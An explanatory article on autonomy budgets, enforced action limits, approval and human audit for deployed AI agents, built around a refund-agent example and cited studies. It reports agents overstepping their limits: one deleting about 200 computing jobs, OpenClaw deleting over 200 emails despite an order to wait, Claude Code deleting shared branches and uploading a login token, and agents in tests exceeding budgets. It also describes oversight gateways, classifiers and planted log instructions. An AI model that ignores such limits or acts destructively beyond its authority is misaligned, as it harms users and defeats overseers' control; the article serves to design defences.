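# Autonomy Budgets and Human Audit for Deployed AI Agents

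## What is an autonomy budget, and what counts as a human audit?

An autonomy budget is an enforced limit, set in advance, on how much an AI agent may do on its own before it must stop or ask a person. The limit can be a number of actions, a sum of money, a length of time, or some measure of reach or risk. A human audit is a later examination, by someone who can impose consequences, of what the agent did and whether its oversight worked. Organisations use agents largely because agents keep working when their users stop watching, and requiring a person to approve every step would remove most of that benefit. Even with no approvals, an organisation would still have to decide how far an agent may go before someone finds out what it has done.

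Two parties usually share that decision. The developer builds the model or the agent, and the deployer puts it to work and sets its limits. If a shop buys an agent from a software company to handle the 2,000 refund requests it receives each day, the software company is the developer and the shop is the deployer.

### How an agent's action reaches the world

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task by taking a series of actions through software tools. The model alone only produces text. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli et al., 2026) describes how that text leads to actions. The model receives definitions of the available tools and writes a structured call that names one tool and the values to pass to it. The software that hosts the model runs the call and returns the result to the model, which may use it to choose the next step.

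Suppose a customer tells the shop that a $32 kettle arrived cracked. The agent calls one tool to look up the order and another to open the customer's photo. It then calls the payment tool with the order number and the amount. Money moves only when the host software passes that last call to the payment system.

Engineers call the host software the harness. In *When Agents Act Unwatched*, Shi and DiFranzo (2026) describe the model as proposing an action and the harness as setting the conditions under which that proposal can affect outside systems. This division makes an enforceable limit possible, because a program between the model and the payment system can count refunds and refuse the next one regardless of what the model writes.

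Each tool use counts as one action, whether the agent reads data or changes it. Looking up an order changes nothing, but it shows the agent the customer's address. The agent also acts on authority borrowed from people. In a refund, the customer makes the request, the money belongs to the shop, and the agent holds a credential that the payment system accepts. Surapani and colleagues therefore consider a valid credential insufficient, and want the system to check, at each action, whether the right person authorised that particular operation for that particular task.

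### Autonomy as a design choice

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without its user's involvement. They argue that developers can choose an agent's level of autonomy independently of its capabilities and environment. A highly capable agent has low autonomy if it must consult its user before each action, while an agent that can only call a calculator has high autonomy if it runs unsupervised in the background all day.

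They imagine one agent with the same model, computer and tools (screen navigation, web browsing, code execution and document writing) at every level. The user always asks for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since the release of ChatGPT. Only the user's role changes, and each of the five roles defines a level.

| Level | User's role | What the agent does with the request | What the user can still do |
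|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Suggests searches, summarises reports and completes code while the user plans and drives the work | Control everything; the agent acts only when the user calls on it or approves |
| 2 | Collaborator | Drafts a plan, then does its share of the tasks alongside the user | Edit the plan and take over the agent's work at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | Plans and does the work, consulting the user on direction and sources | Comment, pause the agent and request changes, though perhaps not take over |
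| 4 | Approver | Works alone until it needs a password, meets an obstacle it cannot clear or reaches an action that requires sign-off | Approve or refuse at those points, some of which the user names beforehand |
| 5 | Observer | Produces the whole report and works around every obstacle | Read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch |

These sketches of an imaginary agent show that the two properties can vary separately in principle, but measuring them separately is harder. Feng and colleagues propose giving an agent benchmark tasks with a helper on standby and recording the least help it needs to pass. But an agent that stalls because its designer made it ask and an agent that fails because it is not good enough both need the helper, so the test could place them at the same level. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy* (Cihon, Stein, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) instead scores the code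 that runs the agent, by impact and by oversight, without running the agent. This fits the idea of autonomy as something people build around a model, though code gives little information about how a user and an agent interact in practice.

Products on the market seldom stay at one autonomy level. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of 30 deployed agents, reports that several business platforms operate at levels 1 or 2 while the user designs an agent, but the finished agent often runs at levels 3 to 5, triggered by a new email or a database change. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) points out that deployers in high-stakes work often choose a low level on purpose because it forces checkpoints and keeps decisions with people.

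The levels leave two gaps in human governance. First, Feng and colleagues allow the "user" to be another AI agent, so a level 4 agent may have an approver but no human one. (A model or program that allows or blocks actions in place of a human approver performs automated review, not approval.) Second, the levels describe the role that a design offers, not what the person in that role actually does. Feng and colleagues note that an agent that can earn money after one easy approval carries much the same risk as one that earns it alone. They propose that outside bodies certify the highest level at which an agent may operate.

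### The budget, and what people mean by it

The levels define a person's role but not how much the agent may do before the person must perform that role. An autonomy budget sets that amount.

The shop starts cautiously by letting its agent settle 200 of the 2,000 daily refund requests alone, at up to $50 each. The agent passes every other request to the staff with a recommendation, and a member of staff allows or refuses the refund before any money moves. If the agent paid all 200 wrongly at the full amount, the shop would lose $10,000 that day. The shop wants the agent to handle some requests alone because approving all 2,000, at one minute each, would take more than 33 hours of staff time every day.

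An ordinary software permission could not express this, because it is either on or off. Malhotra (2026), an engineer at the AI developer Anthropic, describes an example in the talk *Give the Agent a Budget, Not a Token*. An agent was deleting computing jobs that it had identified as no longer useful. One stage of its selection returned nothing, which removed the filter, so the command matched every job instead of a few. About 200 jobs disappeared in 90 seconds, along with the work of roughly 20 engineers. The agent was using its operator's credential, so it had permission to delete them all. Removing that permission would have created a different problem, because the agent would eventually encounter a legitimate deletion and a person would have to do it instead. Malhotra recommends that the deployer decide how much the agent may do, how fast, what it can undo by itself and who will notice.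 This is one engineer's account of one incident, and he does not know how much of the work was unrecoverable, but the mechanism is easy to follow.

The phrase "autonomy budget" has no settled meaning. In its narrowest use, it is a cap on a single run. *Autonomy Budgets*, an entry in AI Design Patterns, an online collection of interface designs, gives the example of an agent that pauses for review after 30 minutes or 50 actions, whichever comes first. *Agent Autonomy Budgets* (2026), from ArkForge, a company that sells software for certifying such limits, applies the phrase to the number and scope of an agent's independent decisions. It compares the agent to an employee who may spend $500 before a manager has to approve. In its example, an agent with permission to manage support tickets sends eight replies to customers in one run, and nobody had set a limit on how many it could send.

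Bhati (2026) uses the term most broadly, in *Beyond Code Generation*, a study of the economics of coding agents. Bhati calls autonomy a "budgeted privilege" and limits it by money, risk and human attention together. On this view, an agent can run out of budget without spending any money if the people who would check its work have no hours left. Bhati offers the idea as a construct for others to validate, and it is closer to a method for allocating work across an organisation than to a counter in a program.

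A near relation goes by another name. Sahoo (2026), in *The Controllability Trap*, proposes an "Irreversibility Budget" for military agents. Each tool call *a* receives a score ι(*a*) between 0 and 1 for how hard it is to undo, and the system keeps a running total:

I(t) = ι(a₁) + ι(a₂) + … + ι(aₜ)

When the total reaches the commander's limit, the agent pauses until a person authorises it again. Sahoo adds up the scores because a series of minor actions, each authorised, can together commit a force to something it cannot undo. He demonstrates the scheme only on an invented drone mission.

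A budget differs from advice because it is enforced. An agent whose instructions ask it to send no more than five emails may still send more. Docker's *Budget* page, part of the documentation for its agent software, describes enforced limits. The deployer can limit the money, working time and tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes) that a run uses, and a run that crosses a limit stops with a message identifying it. Every limit is optional, and none is set by default.

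### Before, during and after the action

People can come in at different moments, and the moment decides what they are able to do.

Approval is a person's decision to allow or refuse an action before it happens. For example, a shop employee sees the agent's recommendation to refund $80, notices that the customer has already had a refund on the same order, and refuses. If an agent asks only after taking an irreversible action, *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) classes the exchange as notification rather than control.

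Monitoring happens while the agent works. Malhotra describes an agent that investigated failed software tests, opening a new thread for each failure. His team tracked the number of threads per hour, and one morning an alert paged the engineer on duty because the count was far above normal. Each thread looked reasonable on its own, but dozens contained the same error, caused by a single infrastructure fault. Someone who monitors an agent also needs a way to intervene, and *The 2025 AI Agent Index* found documented controls for pausing or stopping in 20 of its 30 products.

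An audit happens after the agent has acted. At the end of the month, the shop's finance manager samples 100 of the refunds the agent paid on its own, compares them with the warehouse's record of returned goods, and finds that six were for goods that were never returned. She then samples 100 refunds that the staff approved, to see whether they are catching such cases. She uses her authority to lower the agent's cap and change how the staff work.

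That authority is part of what makes this an audit. Shi and DiFranzo explain that accountability needs a forum that can question, judge and require correction. A log is evidence for such a forum, but it holds no one to account if nobody with power reads it. The agent's own summary of its work isn't enough either, because the agent is then reporting on itself. Shi and DiFranzo examined 63 public papers and documents about agents for controls that a reader could identify. Records of the agent's activity were clearly visible in 37 of them, the independence of whoever checks the result in 4, and a way for an affected person to challenge an action in 1. They chose the documents for their technical detail, and companies may have controls that they do not publish, so the counts describe what outsiders can see.

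Much checking in practice falls short of an audit. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced software developers, 12 of them from the authors' own company, Microsoft. The developers set controls before giving the agent a task, planned jointly with it, watched it run and reviewed its work afterwards. In that review, they checked the output of a job they had delegated themselves, sometimes by taking passed tests as proof that the code was right. An audit would also examine whether that kind of checking works.

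### The three losses

An agent in unattended operation runs with no human approving its actions. In self-governing operation, there is also no human auditing its actions or controlling its limits.

An agent can remain under human governance even when nobody approves its individual actions. Suppose a shop's agent settles 200 small refunds on a Sunday, when the office is empty, then reaches the cap a person has set and leaves the rest of the queue for Monday. On Monday the finance manager checks thirty of the refunds, finds five that the agent should have refused, and cuts the cap to 100. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) describes the general form of this arrangement, in which people exercise control before and after the agent acts instead of during the action.

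The second loss can happen without anybody deciding on it. The manager gets busy and the records pile up unread. The agent still works under a cap that a person chose, but nobody learns whether the cap is still right. The third loss comes when people no longer control the cap. Perhaps the agent's tools can edit the settings file that holds it, or another program raises it after every week without complaints and nobody in the shop can lower it. After all three losses, the shop has a self-governing system, but on an ordinary day it would look much as it did before, with refunds going out and most customers content.

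Level 5 is therefore not the same as self-governing operation. The observer in Feng and colleagues' scheme still has an activity log and an off-switch, so a person who reads the log and would use the switch keeps some control over the agent. The label "fully autonomous" obscures this difference. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), fully autonomous agents are not yet in operation, while *The 2025 AI Agent Index* already places browser agents at levels 4 to 5. Whether an agent is self-governing depends on facts outside its design, such as who reads its log, who can change its cap, and whether they still do.

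## What should an agent's budget limit, and how large should it be?

The shop in the refund example set two limits, 200 refunds a day and $50 a refund, and it needs both. With only one of them, the agent could still empty the account, through either a single large refund or thousands of small ones. Capping any single quantity leaves some other harm unbounded, so a useful budget usually combines several limits.

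| Quantity | Example for the refund agent | Harm the limit bounds | Harm that can still happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of actions | 200 refunds a day | A flood of repeated payments | One very large payment |
| Changes per hour | 30 refunds an hour | A fault that spreads before staff notice | A slow fault that lasts for weeks |
| Money | $50 a refund, $10,000 a day | Cash paid out in error | Leaked data, unfair refusals |
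| Running time | One hour per batch of requests | Work that never ends | Damage done within minutes |
| Computing cost | $40 of model use a day | A runaway bill from the model's provider | Harm from actions that cost little to compute |
| Data and systems reached | Recent orders only, no payroll | The number of people and systems a fault can touch | Misuse of data the agent needs for its job |
| Irreversible actions | No deletion of customer accounts | Losses nobody can repair | Repairable damage that nobody notices in time |
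| Human attention | 1,200 requests a day passed to staff | An approval queue longer than the working day | Careless decisions within the queue |

Limits on number, speed and time mostly guard against repetition. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) describes an agent that manages Kubernetes, software that runs and restarts programs across many machines. The agent keeps restarting a program that fails because of a database fault, and each restart worsens the outage. A limit on how often the agent may change the same program would stop it after a few attempts, and a person would take over. Podala Narasimha considers such loops the most likely harm in practice, because they need no attacker.

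What the limit counts matters as much as its size. To prevent the mass deletion in Malhotra's account, the limit would have had to count deleted jobs. A one-hour time limit would not have prevented it, and neither would a limit on the number of commands, because a single command was enough.

Computing cost is the easiest quantity to cap, since providers already bill for it. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) collects 63 confirmed cases of agents overspending on computing, all from public reports about open-source agent software. The largest loss, reported by one user, was about $2,150. Khan chose projects partly because they had such complaints, so the cases show that the problem recurs but not how common it is. A cap on computing cost would limit these losses, but it would do little for the shop, whose agent could pay out more than four times $2,150 in one day while using very little computing.

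A cap can also be too low. *A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution* (2026) points out that an agent can stay within its spending cap and still stop with nothing usable. It proposes making the agent save a draft or checkpoint once it has spent a significant amount without producing anything.

Limits on reach apply to combinations of abilities as well as amounts. An agent that can read customers' addresses may be harmless, as may one that can email anyone, but an agent that can do both could send the addresses to a stranger. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) proposes an "individual-autonomy budget" to address this. It scores how far apart two actions are in an organisation's security structure and caps that score for any pair of actions one agent can take. The cap also covers actions the agent could bring about by influencing other agents.

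### Money, risk and attention in one formula

In September 2026, Bhati proposed an "Agentic Autonomy Budget" for software development that draws several of these quantities together. It consists of three budgets:

- **Money and computing** covers the model, its tools, automated tests and any attempts that run in parallel.
- **Reliability and risk** covers the expected impact of failures, security exposure, how far damage could spread and whether anyone could reverse it.
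- **Human attention** covers answering the agent's questions, reviewing and approving its work, debugging and responding to incidents.

A plan has to fit within all three. To choose among plans, Bhati gives a formula:

p* = arg maxₚ [ E(V_prod(p)) − λ·C(p) − μ·E(L_failure(p)) − ν·H(p) ]

- *p* is one way of doing the task, including the choice of model, tests and reviewers, and *p\** is the plan with the highest score.
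- E(V_prod(p)) is the expected value of the work that passes every check the organisation requires. A code change that fails a required test contributes nothing.
- C(p) is the cost in money and computing.
- E(L_failure(p)) is the expected loss from failures, which is the size of each possible failure multiplied by its probability.
- H(p) is the human attention the plan is likely to need.
- λ, μ and ν are weights that put cost, loss and attention on the same scale as value.

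Some security rules, company policies and reliability targets are mandatory, and a plan that breaks one is rejected regardless of its score. Bhati concedes that the weights are organisational policy, not universal constants.

The weights on cost and loss can change which option scores higher, as an invented example shows. Suppose the shop compares two ways of handling 200 refunds, worth $400 to it either way. If the agent settles them alone, computing costs $20, the shop expects to lose $100 on wrong refunds, and staff spend half an hour answering questions. If staff approve each refund, computing still costs $20, the expected loss falls to $30, and approval takes 200 minutes. With staff time at $30 an hour and a weight of 1 on cost and loss, the agent working alone scores 265 and staff approval scores 250. If the shop doubles the weight on losses, the scores become 165 and 220, so staff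 approval scores higher.

The formula is weak as a safety limit because it uses the expected loss, so a disaster with a tiny probability hardly changes the score. A one-in-a-million chance of losing $10 million subtracts only $10 at a weight of 1. The formula can help deployers choose between reasonable plans, but they still need a separate limit on the worst case.

### Limits by type of action and environment

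Varying the agent's freedom by action and environment can limit the worst case. Software teams usually try changes in a development environment, test them in staging, and run the version that customers use in production. Podala Narasimha pairs each of these environments with each of four types of action.

| Type of action | Development | Staging | Production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observe (read data) | Automatic | Automatic | Automatic |
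| Propose (draft a change or do a trial run) | Automatic | Automatic | Automatic, but a person reviews the draft and puts it into effect |
| Act (change something) | Automatic | Agent acts and notifies a person | Approval |
| Destroy (delete something) | Approval | Approval | Denied |

The rules become stricter towards the bottom right, where a mistake does the most damage. A bad restart in development may take up a few engineers' afternoon, while the same restart in production can cut off customers. In the "propose" row, the agent is still useful in production because it can prepare a complete repair without changing anything. Actions in an automatic cell still need a budget, and Podala Narasimha adds limits on each agent's tool calls, changes per period, tokens and spending. The paper reports no measurements of how well the scheme works.

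Automatic reads in production are reasonable only because other parts of the design keep passwords away from the agent and restrict which outside addresses it can contact. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) is more cautious. Its rules also depend on the value at stake and the source of the instruction, which gives 84 combinations. The agent may act alone in 7 of them, a person reviews the action in 42, and the system refuses it in 35. If an instruction comes from a retrieved document, a person must review even a read, because an attacker may have planted it.

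These counts do not measure reviewers' workload, since some combinations may come up a thousand times a day and others never. The shop's staff would have a heavy workload because the rules treat every payment as irreversible and require them to approve even a $5 refund.

*Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that run networks and computer services, suggests that what to cap also depends on the agent's authority. It proposes limiting tool calls for an agent that only reads, diagnosis time for one that investigates faults, and risk and time for one that applies changes. An agent that repairs systems continuously would have limits on how often it acts and how much risk it takes, along with scheduled audits of its repeated actions. There is little evidence for giving the most autonomous agents large budgets. Of the 13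 operational systems reviewed, eight only read data and five could propose or make limited changes. None demonstrated broad, continuous control with independent checks.

### From a daily cap to an exposure

None of these schemes gives a number for the cap. A deployer can derive one from the largest loss it is willing to bear. Exposure is the most harm an agent could do before a person would next notice and be able to stop it. For harm that builds up from many similar actions, it is a simple product:

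exposure = largest loss per action × actions allowed per day × days until someone looks

The shop's agent can pay out $50 × 200 = $10,000 a day. If the finance manager audits its refunds once a week, the exposure is $10,000 × 7 = $70,000. The same relation gives the cap when the shop starts from the loss it can bear:

largest daily cap = loss the deployer can bear ÷ days until someone looks

| Time between audits | Exposure at 200 refunds a day | Refunds a day that keep exposure within $70,000 |
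|---|---|---|
| 1 day | $10,000 | 1,400 |
| 2 days | $20,000 | 700 |
| 7 days | $70,000 | 200 |
| 30 days | $300,000 | 46 |

A shorter audit interval therefore allows a larger cap. By auditing daily instead of weekly, the shop could let the agent settle 1,400 refunds a day without increasing its exposure. Suppose each audit covers 100 refunds and each refund takes five minutes to check. Six more audits a week would take about 50 hours. The larger cap would spare staff 1,200 approvals a day, saving 140 hours a week at one minute each. The time saved would more than cover the extra audits, but the shop would still want evidence of good conduct before raising the cap.

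Staff time can also set a minimum for the cap. If employees have 20 hours a day for approvals, they can handle 1,200 of the 2,000 requests. The agent must settle the other 800 alone or the queue will grow. At $50 each, 800 refunds put $40,000 a day at risk, so someone must review them at least every 1.75 days to keep the possible loss within $70,000. If nobody can, the shop has to lower the $50 limit, hire more staff, let customers wait or accept a larger possible loss.

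The calculation assumes that whoever does the audit will notice the problem and stop it at once. If the manager needs two more days to finish a weekly audit and change the cap, the shop could lose up to $90,000. If each weekly audit has only an even chance of catching a particular fault, the fault will last two weeks on average and could last much longer. An agent that wasted its whole allowance would cost the shop $140,000 on average.

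Exposure is also the maximum possible loss, not the expected one. In the finance manager's monthly sample, 6 of 100 refunds were wrong. At that rate the shop would lose at most about $600 a day, or $4,200 a week. The $4,200 figure belongs in a comparison of costs such as Bhati's formula. The $70,000 figure is what the shop could lose in a week if a software fault or a successful fraud made every refund wrong.

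### Many small harms

A limit on each action does not limit the total. In an example from *Compositional Policy Violations* (2026), an agent may spend up to $100 on a purchase without approval and up to $250 a day. If it makes three $90 purchases in one day, each is within the first limit, but the $270 total exceeds the second. A system that checks only individual purchases will allow all three. *SoK* (2026), a review of payments between agents on blockchains, describes the same gap in rules that restrict each payment's amount and recipient, since a series of valid payments can exceed what the user intended.

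A daily total solves the problem only if it adds up the right things. *EAIR* (2026), a test of agents in a simulated company, lets each service agent give a customer up to $20 in credit. A customer may receive no more than $40 a quarter, but the limit appears only in an employee handbook that agents have to search for, and no software enforces it. A simulated customer asks different agents for compensation, hides the earlier payments, and can collect $100 in five contacts. The agents also have a reason to pay, because payments raise their customer satisfaction scores.

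The refund agent has the same weakness. Its caps would allow one customer to collect $50 on each of 200 invented complaints in a day. The shop also needs a limit per customer, but a fraudster with 200 accounts could get around that too.

Splitting can also turn a refusal into an unwanted partial payment. In a test for *Progressive Skill Discovery as Access Control for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), an operator asked for a $1,200 refund from an agent that could pay at most $500 at a time. The agent was supposed to pass the request to someone with more authority. Nine transactions stayed within the limit but still counted as failures because the customer had not agreed to a partial refund. The paper concludes that preventing them would take an extra rule, such as requiring the customer's recorded acceptance or a manager's authorisation.

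### One irreversible act

The exposure formula holds only if harm builds up gradually. If the shop's agent could delete the whole customer database, the full loss could come in the first minute, and a daily audit would protect against this no better than a monthly one.

A budget for irreversible actions can still allow a completely irreversible one. In Sahoo's imagined mission, each drone has an irreversibility budget of 5.0, and a completely irreversible action scores 1, so the drone could take one without stopping. Sahoo partly addresses this by requiring agents to present their planned actions and expected budget use, which gives a commander a chance to object. A deployer could instead set the cap for the most serious actions at zero. In Podala Narasimha's table, the agent may not delete anything in production and needs approval to delete anything elsewhere.

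An agent's remaining budget should never count as permission. In *Agent libOS* (2026), a design for software that runs agents, budgets limit how much permitted work may run but do not authorise any of it. The paper also notes that an accounting failure after an outside action cannot undo that action.

The case for requiring approval is strongest when a single action could cause a larger loss than the deployer can bear. Reversibility alone is a poor guide to whether an action needs approval. The shop may never recover a wrongly paid $50, but it can sensibly let the agent take that risk 200 times a day because it knows the most it can lose.

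### Harm that money does not measure

The refund agent settles only 200 requests a day, but it reads all 2,000 to make recommendations. Each order shows a customer's address. Over a week the agent could leak up to 14,000 addresses, and its spending cap would not reduce that number. An audit could discover the leak but could not make the addresses private again.

Spending is also a misleading measure when an agent is too strict. If the shop lets the agent refuse requests, the agent could turn down hundreds of honest customers and spend less than usual, so a cap on payments would never stop it.

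Such harms need limits in their own units, such as the number of records read, messages sent or people refused. Among the conditions that Bilal and colleagues suggest checking before an agent changes a computer service is a maximum number of affected users. They also suggest a risk score for changes to a network:

risk = α × blast radius + β × novelty + γ × (1 − test coverage)

Blast radius approximates a change's potential impact, novelty measures how far the change departs from patterns known to be safe, and test coverage measures how well existing tests exercise the parts it touches. Changes that few tests cover score higher, and the agent may make a change alone only if its score is below a threshold. Someone still has to choose α, β and γ, just as someone using Bhati's formula has to choose how much a leaked address matters compared with an hour of staff time.

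Numerical limits cannot capture every kind of harm. Podala Narasimha acknowledges that rules can block known bad actions but cannot determine whether a permitted action is wise. An agent might stay within every limit and still give its operators a misleading summary of an outage.

### Several agents, one budget

If the shop runs three copies of its refund agent, each with a cap of $10,000 a day, its weekly exposure becomes $210,000 even though nobody has raised a cap. The copies must share one allowance of $10,000 a day to keep the exposure at $70,000.

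Agents have trouble sharing a budget when staying within it depends on their own restraint. Heng (2026), in *Global Coherence*, gave a team of agents a task with a limit of 20 commands for the whole team. One agent planned, another ran commands and a third checked the result. Ordinary teams broke the limit in all five runs, issuing 57 to 72 commands. When the agents could see a live count, the median number of commands fell from 70 to 29, but the team still broke the limit in four of five runs. When the surrounding software refused commands beyond the limit, every run stopped at 20. In Heng's view, each agent had a good reason for each command, but no agent was responsible for the team's limit.

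Dividing the allowance also kept teams within the limit in all five runs, with 14 commands reserved for the agent that did the work and 6 for the one that checked it. The average task-progress score was 0.960, against 0.874 when the software enforced a shared total, but Heng had also dropped a sign-off requirement, so the scores are not strictly comparable. The results come from one model and one task, with five runs per arrangement. In an earlier round, Heng's limit made no difference because it counted entries in an internal ledger, while the teams ran too many commands.

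Agents can exceed even an enforced total if two of them draw on it at the same moment. Khan tested a counter that several agents could read and update without taking turns, so one could spend money another had already claimed. The agents overspent in all 30 trials. When an ordinary lock made each agent wait its turn, they overspent in none.

*Concordat* (2026), a software library for agents, requires an agent that delegates work to give the other agent part of its own allowance instead of sharing a common pool, so the two cannot spend the same money. An early version accepted negative amounts, which let an agent increase its own budget by delegating. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (2026) deals with crashes. If an agent sends a payment and the system fails before confirming it, the amount stays charged to the budget until the outcome is known. Otherwise,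 a restarted agent could pay the same customer again with money wrongly counted as unspent.

Dividing a group's total budget exactly among its agents may leave one agent stuck while another has allowance to spare. Sahoo's eight drones have individual budgets of 5.0, which add up to 40, but a collective limit of 25. Any one drone can use its full allowance, but the group must stop for authorisation before all eight do.

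Agents can spread mistakes as well as money among themselves, because one agent's unchecked mistake can become the basis of another's work. *BRA-Audit* (2026) calls this spread of unchecked information "exposure", which is different from the possible loss calculated for the shop. In its model, exposure grows with the time since the last check and with the number of later steps that rely on the result. The method places each audit where it would stop the most unchecked information from spreading, so it would check a result that ten agents are about to use before one that nobody needs yet.

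## How are the limits enforced while the agent runs?

A limit that exists only in an agent's instructions works only if the model follows them. In February 2026 Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, gave the open-source agent OpenClaw access to her main email inbox. According to TechBriefly (2026), she asked it to suggest messages to archive or delete and added "don't action until I tell you to". The agent had worked well for weeks on a test inbox where little was at stake, but in the real one it deleted more than 200 emails. In a 23 February post reproduced in IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*, Yue wrote that she had told the agent to "confirm before acting", could not stop it from her phone and had to run to her Mac mini. Krebs on Security (2026) describes screenshots of her messages ordering it to stop.

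Yue's instruction went only to the model. The email service received the deletion requests but not the instruction, so nothing outside the model could block them. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) concludes from this case that an instruction in ordinary language is not necessarily an enforced boundary, and that a person may intervene too late once an agent is running.

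An instruction can also drop out of the text the model works from. A model can take in only a limited amount at once, so agent software shortens the older parts of a long session, which is called compaction. The documentation for Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing software, warns that compaction can remove a user's message that set a boundary. For a hard guarantee, it recommends writing a deny rule in a settings file. The software around the model applies that rule to every matching action, however long the session gets.

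Yan built a program that enforces such rules on an agent's tool calls. When the agent connects, a language model reads each tool's name and description and labels the tool by its consequences, such as spending money or deleting something. For each consequence, the user chooses allow, ask or never. The program checks each call against these rules before it reaches the email service or the bank. With deletion set to "ask", it would have held back the first of Yue's deletions until she answered.

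If two rules apply, the program follows the stricter one, and if a label is missing or doubtful, it asks the user. The labels are the weak point. Yan tested them on 100 tools not used in development, deliberately including ambiguous and high-stakes ones. The label for a tool's main action matched the human consensus for 90% of the tools, and the full set of action labels matched for 69%. The labels also describe a tool in general, so a tool that deletes messages gets the same label whether it deletes one or a thousand.

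### One action through the layers

Podala Narasimha's design for agents that manage Kubernetes combines several checks. It assumes an attacker may fully control the agent, so every limit has to hold no matter what the model writes.

Suppose the shop's checkout program starts to fail and an alert sets such an agent to work. One part of the agent, the reader, goes through the logs and can change nothing. Another part, the planner, can propose changes but receives only the reader's summary, because an attacker could have planted instructions in the logs. The planner proposes restarting the checkout program, and the proposal goes through six steps:

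1. The planner's network connects it only to the model's provider and to a gateway, a program that stands in front of every tool. It has no direct route to the machines that run the checkout, so the request can only go to the gateway.
2. The gateway checks which agent is calling and on whose behalf. The agent may do only what both it and that person have permission to do.
3. Permission rules examine the values in the request as well as the tool it names. They allow a look at the logs, refuse any request to cut a program to zero running copies, and mark a restart in production for approval.
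4. The gateway suspends the restart. It shows the engineer on duty who asked for it, the agent's reason, the exact values and a preview of the effect.
5. The engineer approves. The gateway attaches the approval to a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the tool's name and the values. If any value changes, the fingerprint no longer matches. The approval also expires, so nobody can use it for a different restart next week.
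6. The cluster of machines applies its own rules before it restarts the program. Some of them deliberately repeat the gateway's rules, so one faulty rule is not enough to let a harmful request through.

A single record links all of this, from the alert to the restart, which a later audit will need.

Podala Narasimha analyzes four attacks on the design without running them. In one, an attacker plants an instruction in a log line for the agent to shut down the checkout. The attack would have to get past the separation of reader and planner, then the gateway's rules, then the cluster's own rules.

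After the restart goes through, counters add it to the agent's totals. Counters stop the agent after a set amount of work, regardless of how well the work is going, while a circuit breaker stops it when the work is going badly. In this design, the breaker hands the problem to a person after repeated failed repairs of the same program, after repeated refusals, or when a change does not improve the fault that set off the alert. It would therefore end a restart loop long before the agent used up its daily allowance.

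The design also includes an off-switch, which Yue did not have on her phone. Staff rehearse using it in advance. One command withdraws the agent's credentials, shuts down its running copies, cuts its network connections and ends its sessions with the gateway. Because the agent can act only through the gateway, withdrawing its credentials stops it from acting even if its program keeps running.

All these layers depend on no action proceeding until it passes the check, and on nothing being able to skip the check. *Pre-Action Risk-Graded Assurance for Agent Interactions* (Zagarella, 2026) sets out this requirement. It is one engineer's proposal to the body that writes internet standards, and has no official standing. It also requires the system to treat every earlier check as failed if the record of those checks fails a test for tampering. Engineers call this failing closed. The drawback is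 that a fault in the checking software also stops legitimate work.

The limits need the same protection. Podala Narasimha wants the platform team to control the agent's cloud permissions, so that an agent allowed to edit its own workspace cannot widen those permissions.

### When the budget runs out

After the shop's agent has paid its 200th refund of the day, the gateway refuses the next payment. The agent should then stop paying refunds and continue with work the cap does not cover, such as looking up orders and drafting recommendations for staff to decide on in the morning. It should also list the refunds it paid, the ones it left unpaid, and any payment whose outcome it does not know, so that whoever takes over does not pay a customer twice. The cap has to cover every tool that can move money, because a model that is still trying to finish its task may otherwise pay through one that isn't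 capped.

Stopping an agent at an arbitrary moment can itself cause damage. Suppose the agent replaces a broken kettle by cancelling the old order and then creating a new one. If its allowance runs out between the two steps, the customer has no order. The agent should reserve enough of its allowance for the whole job before starting, or pass the job on without starting it. A visible count helps the agent plan, as it helped Heng's teams.

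If a person is available, the software can ask them whether the agent should continue. Their approval should cover only the pending action or a stated extra amount, because a general permission to continue would remove the limit. If nobody is available, the agent should wait or shut down.

### Automated review in Claude Code

Approvals take staff time, so some deployers give the approver's job to a model. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March 2026, describes such a system. Until then, Claude Code had asked its user before running commands or changing files, unless the user turned the prompts off or confined the agent to an isolated environment. Anthropic had also logged cases in which the agent did more than its user wanted, such as deleting shared copies of code after misreading an instruction and uploading an engineer's login token to an internal computing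 cluster.

Auto mode sorts actions into three tiers:

| Tier | Actions | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reading and searching files, other tools that cannot change anything, and actions that the user's own rules allow | Run without review |
| 2 | Creating and editing files inside the project folder | Run without review; the user can inspect the edits later in the project's version history |
| 3 | Everything else, including system commands, web requests, outside services, new sub-agents and changes outside the folder | A classifier allows or blocks each one |

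Some users write very broad rules to avoid the prompts, such as one that allows any system command. Auto mode suspends these rules while it is on, because otherwise the classifier would never review the commands that can do the most damage.

The classifier is a second language model that works in two stages. The first stage gives a one-word verdict and has instructions to lean towards blocking. The second runs only on actions the first has flagged, and reasons through the same material before deciding. Most actions clear the first stage, so the second, which is slower and uses more compute, rarely runs.

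The classifier has to decide whether the user authorised an action, which is a narrower question than whether the action serves the user's goal. In one of Anthropic's examples, a user asks the agent to "clean up old branches" (old lines of development in a project), and the agent issues a command to delete them from the shared server. Auto mode should block this, because the deletion is irreversible and the vague request may have covered only the copies on the user's own machine.

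The classifier receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls from the session. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent cannot argue for its own action. It also removes tool results, since a web page or file could contain planted instructions. A separate check scans those results and warns the agent when something looks like an attempt to hijack it.

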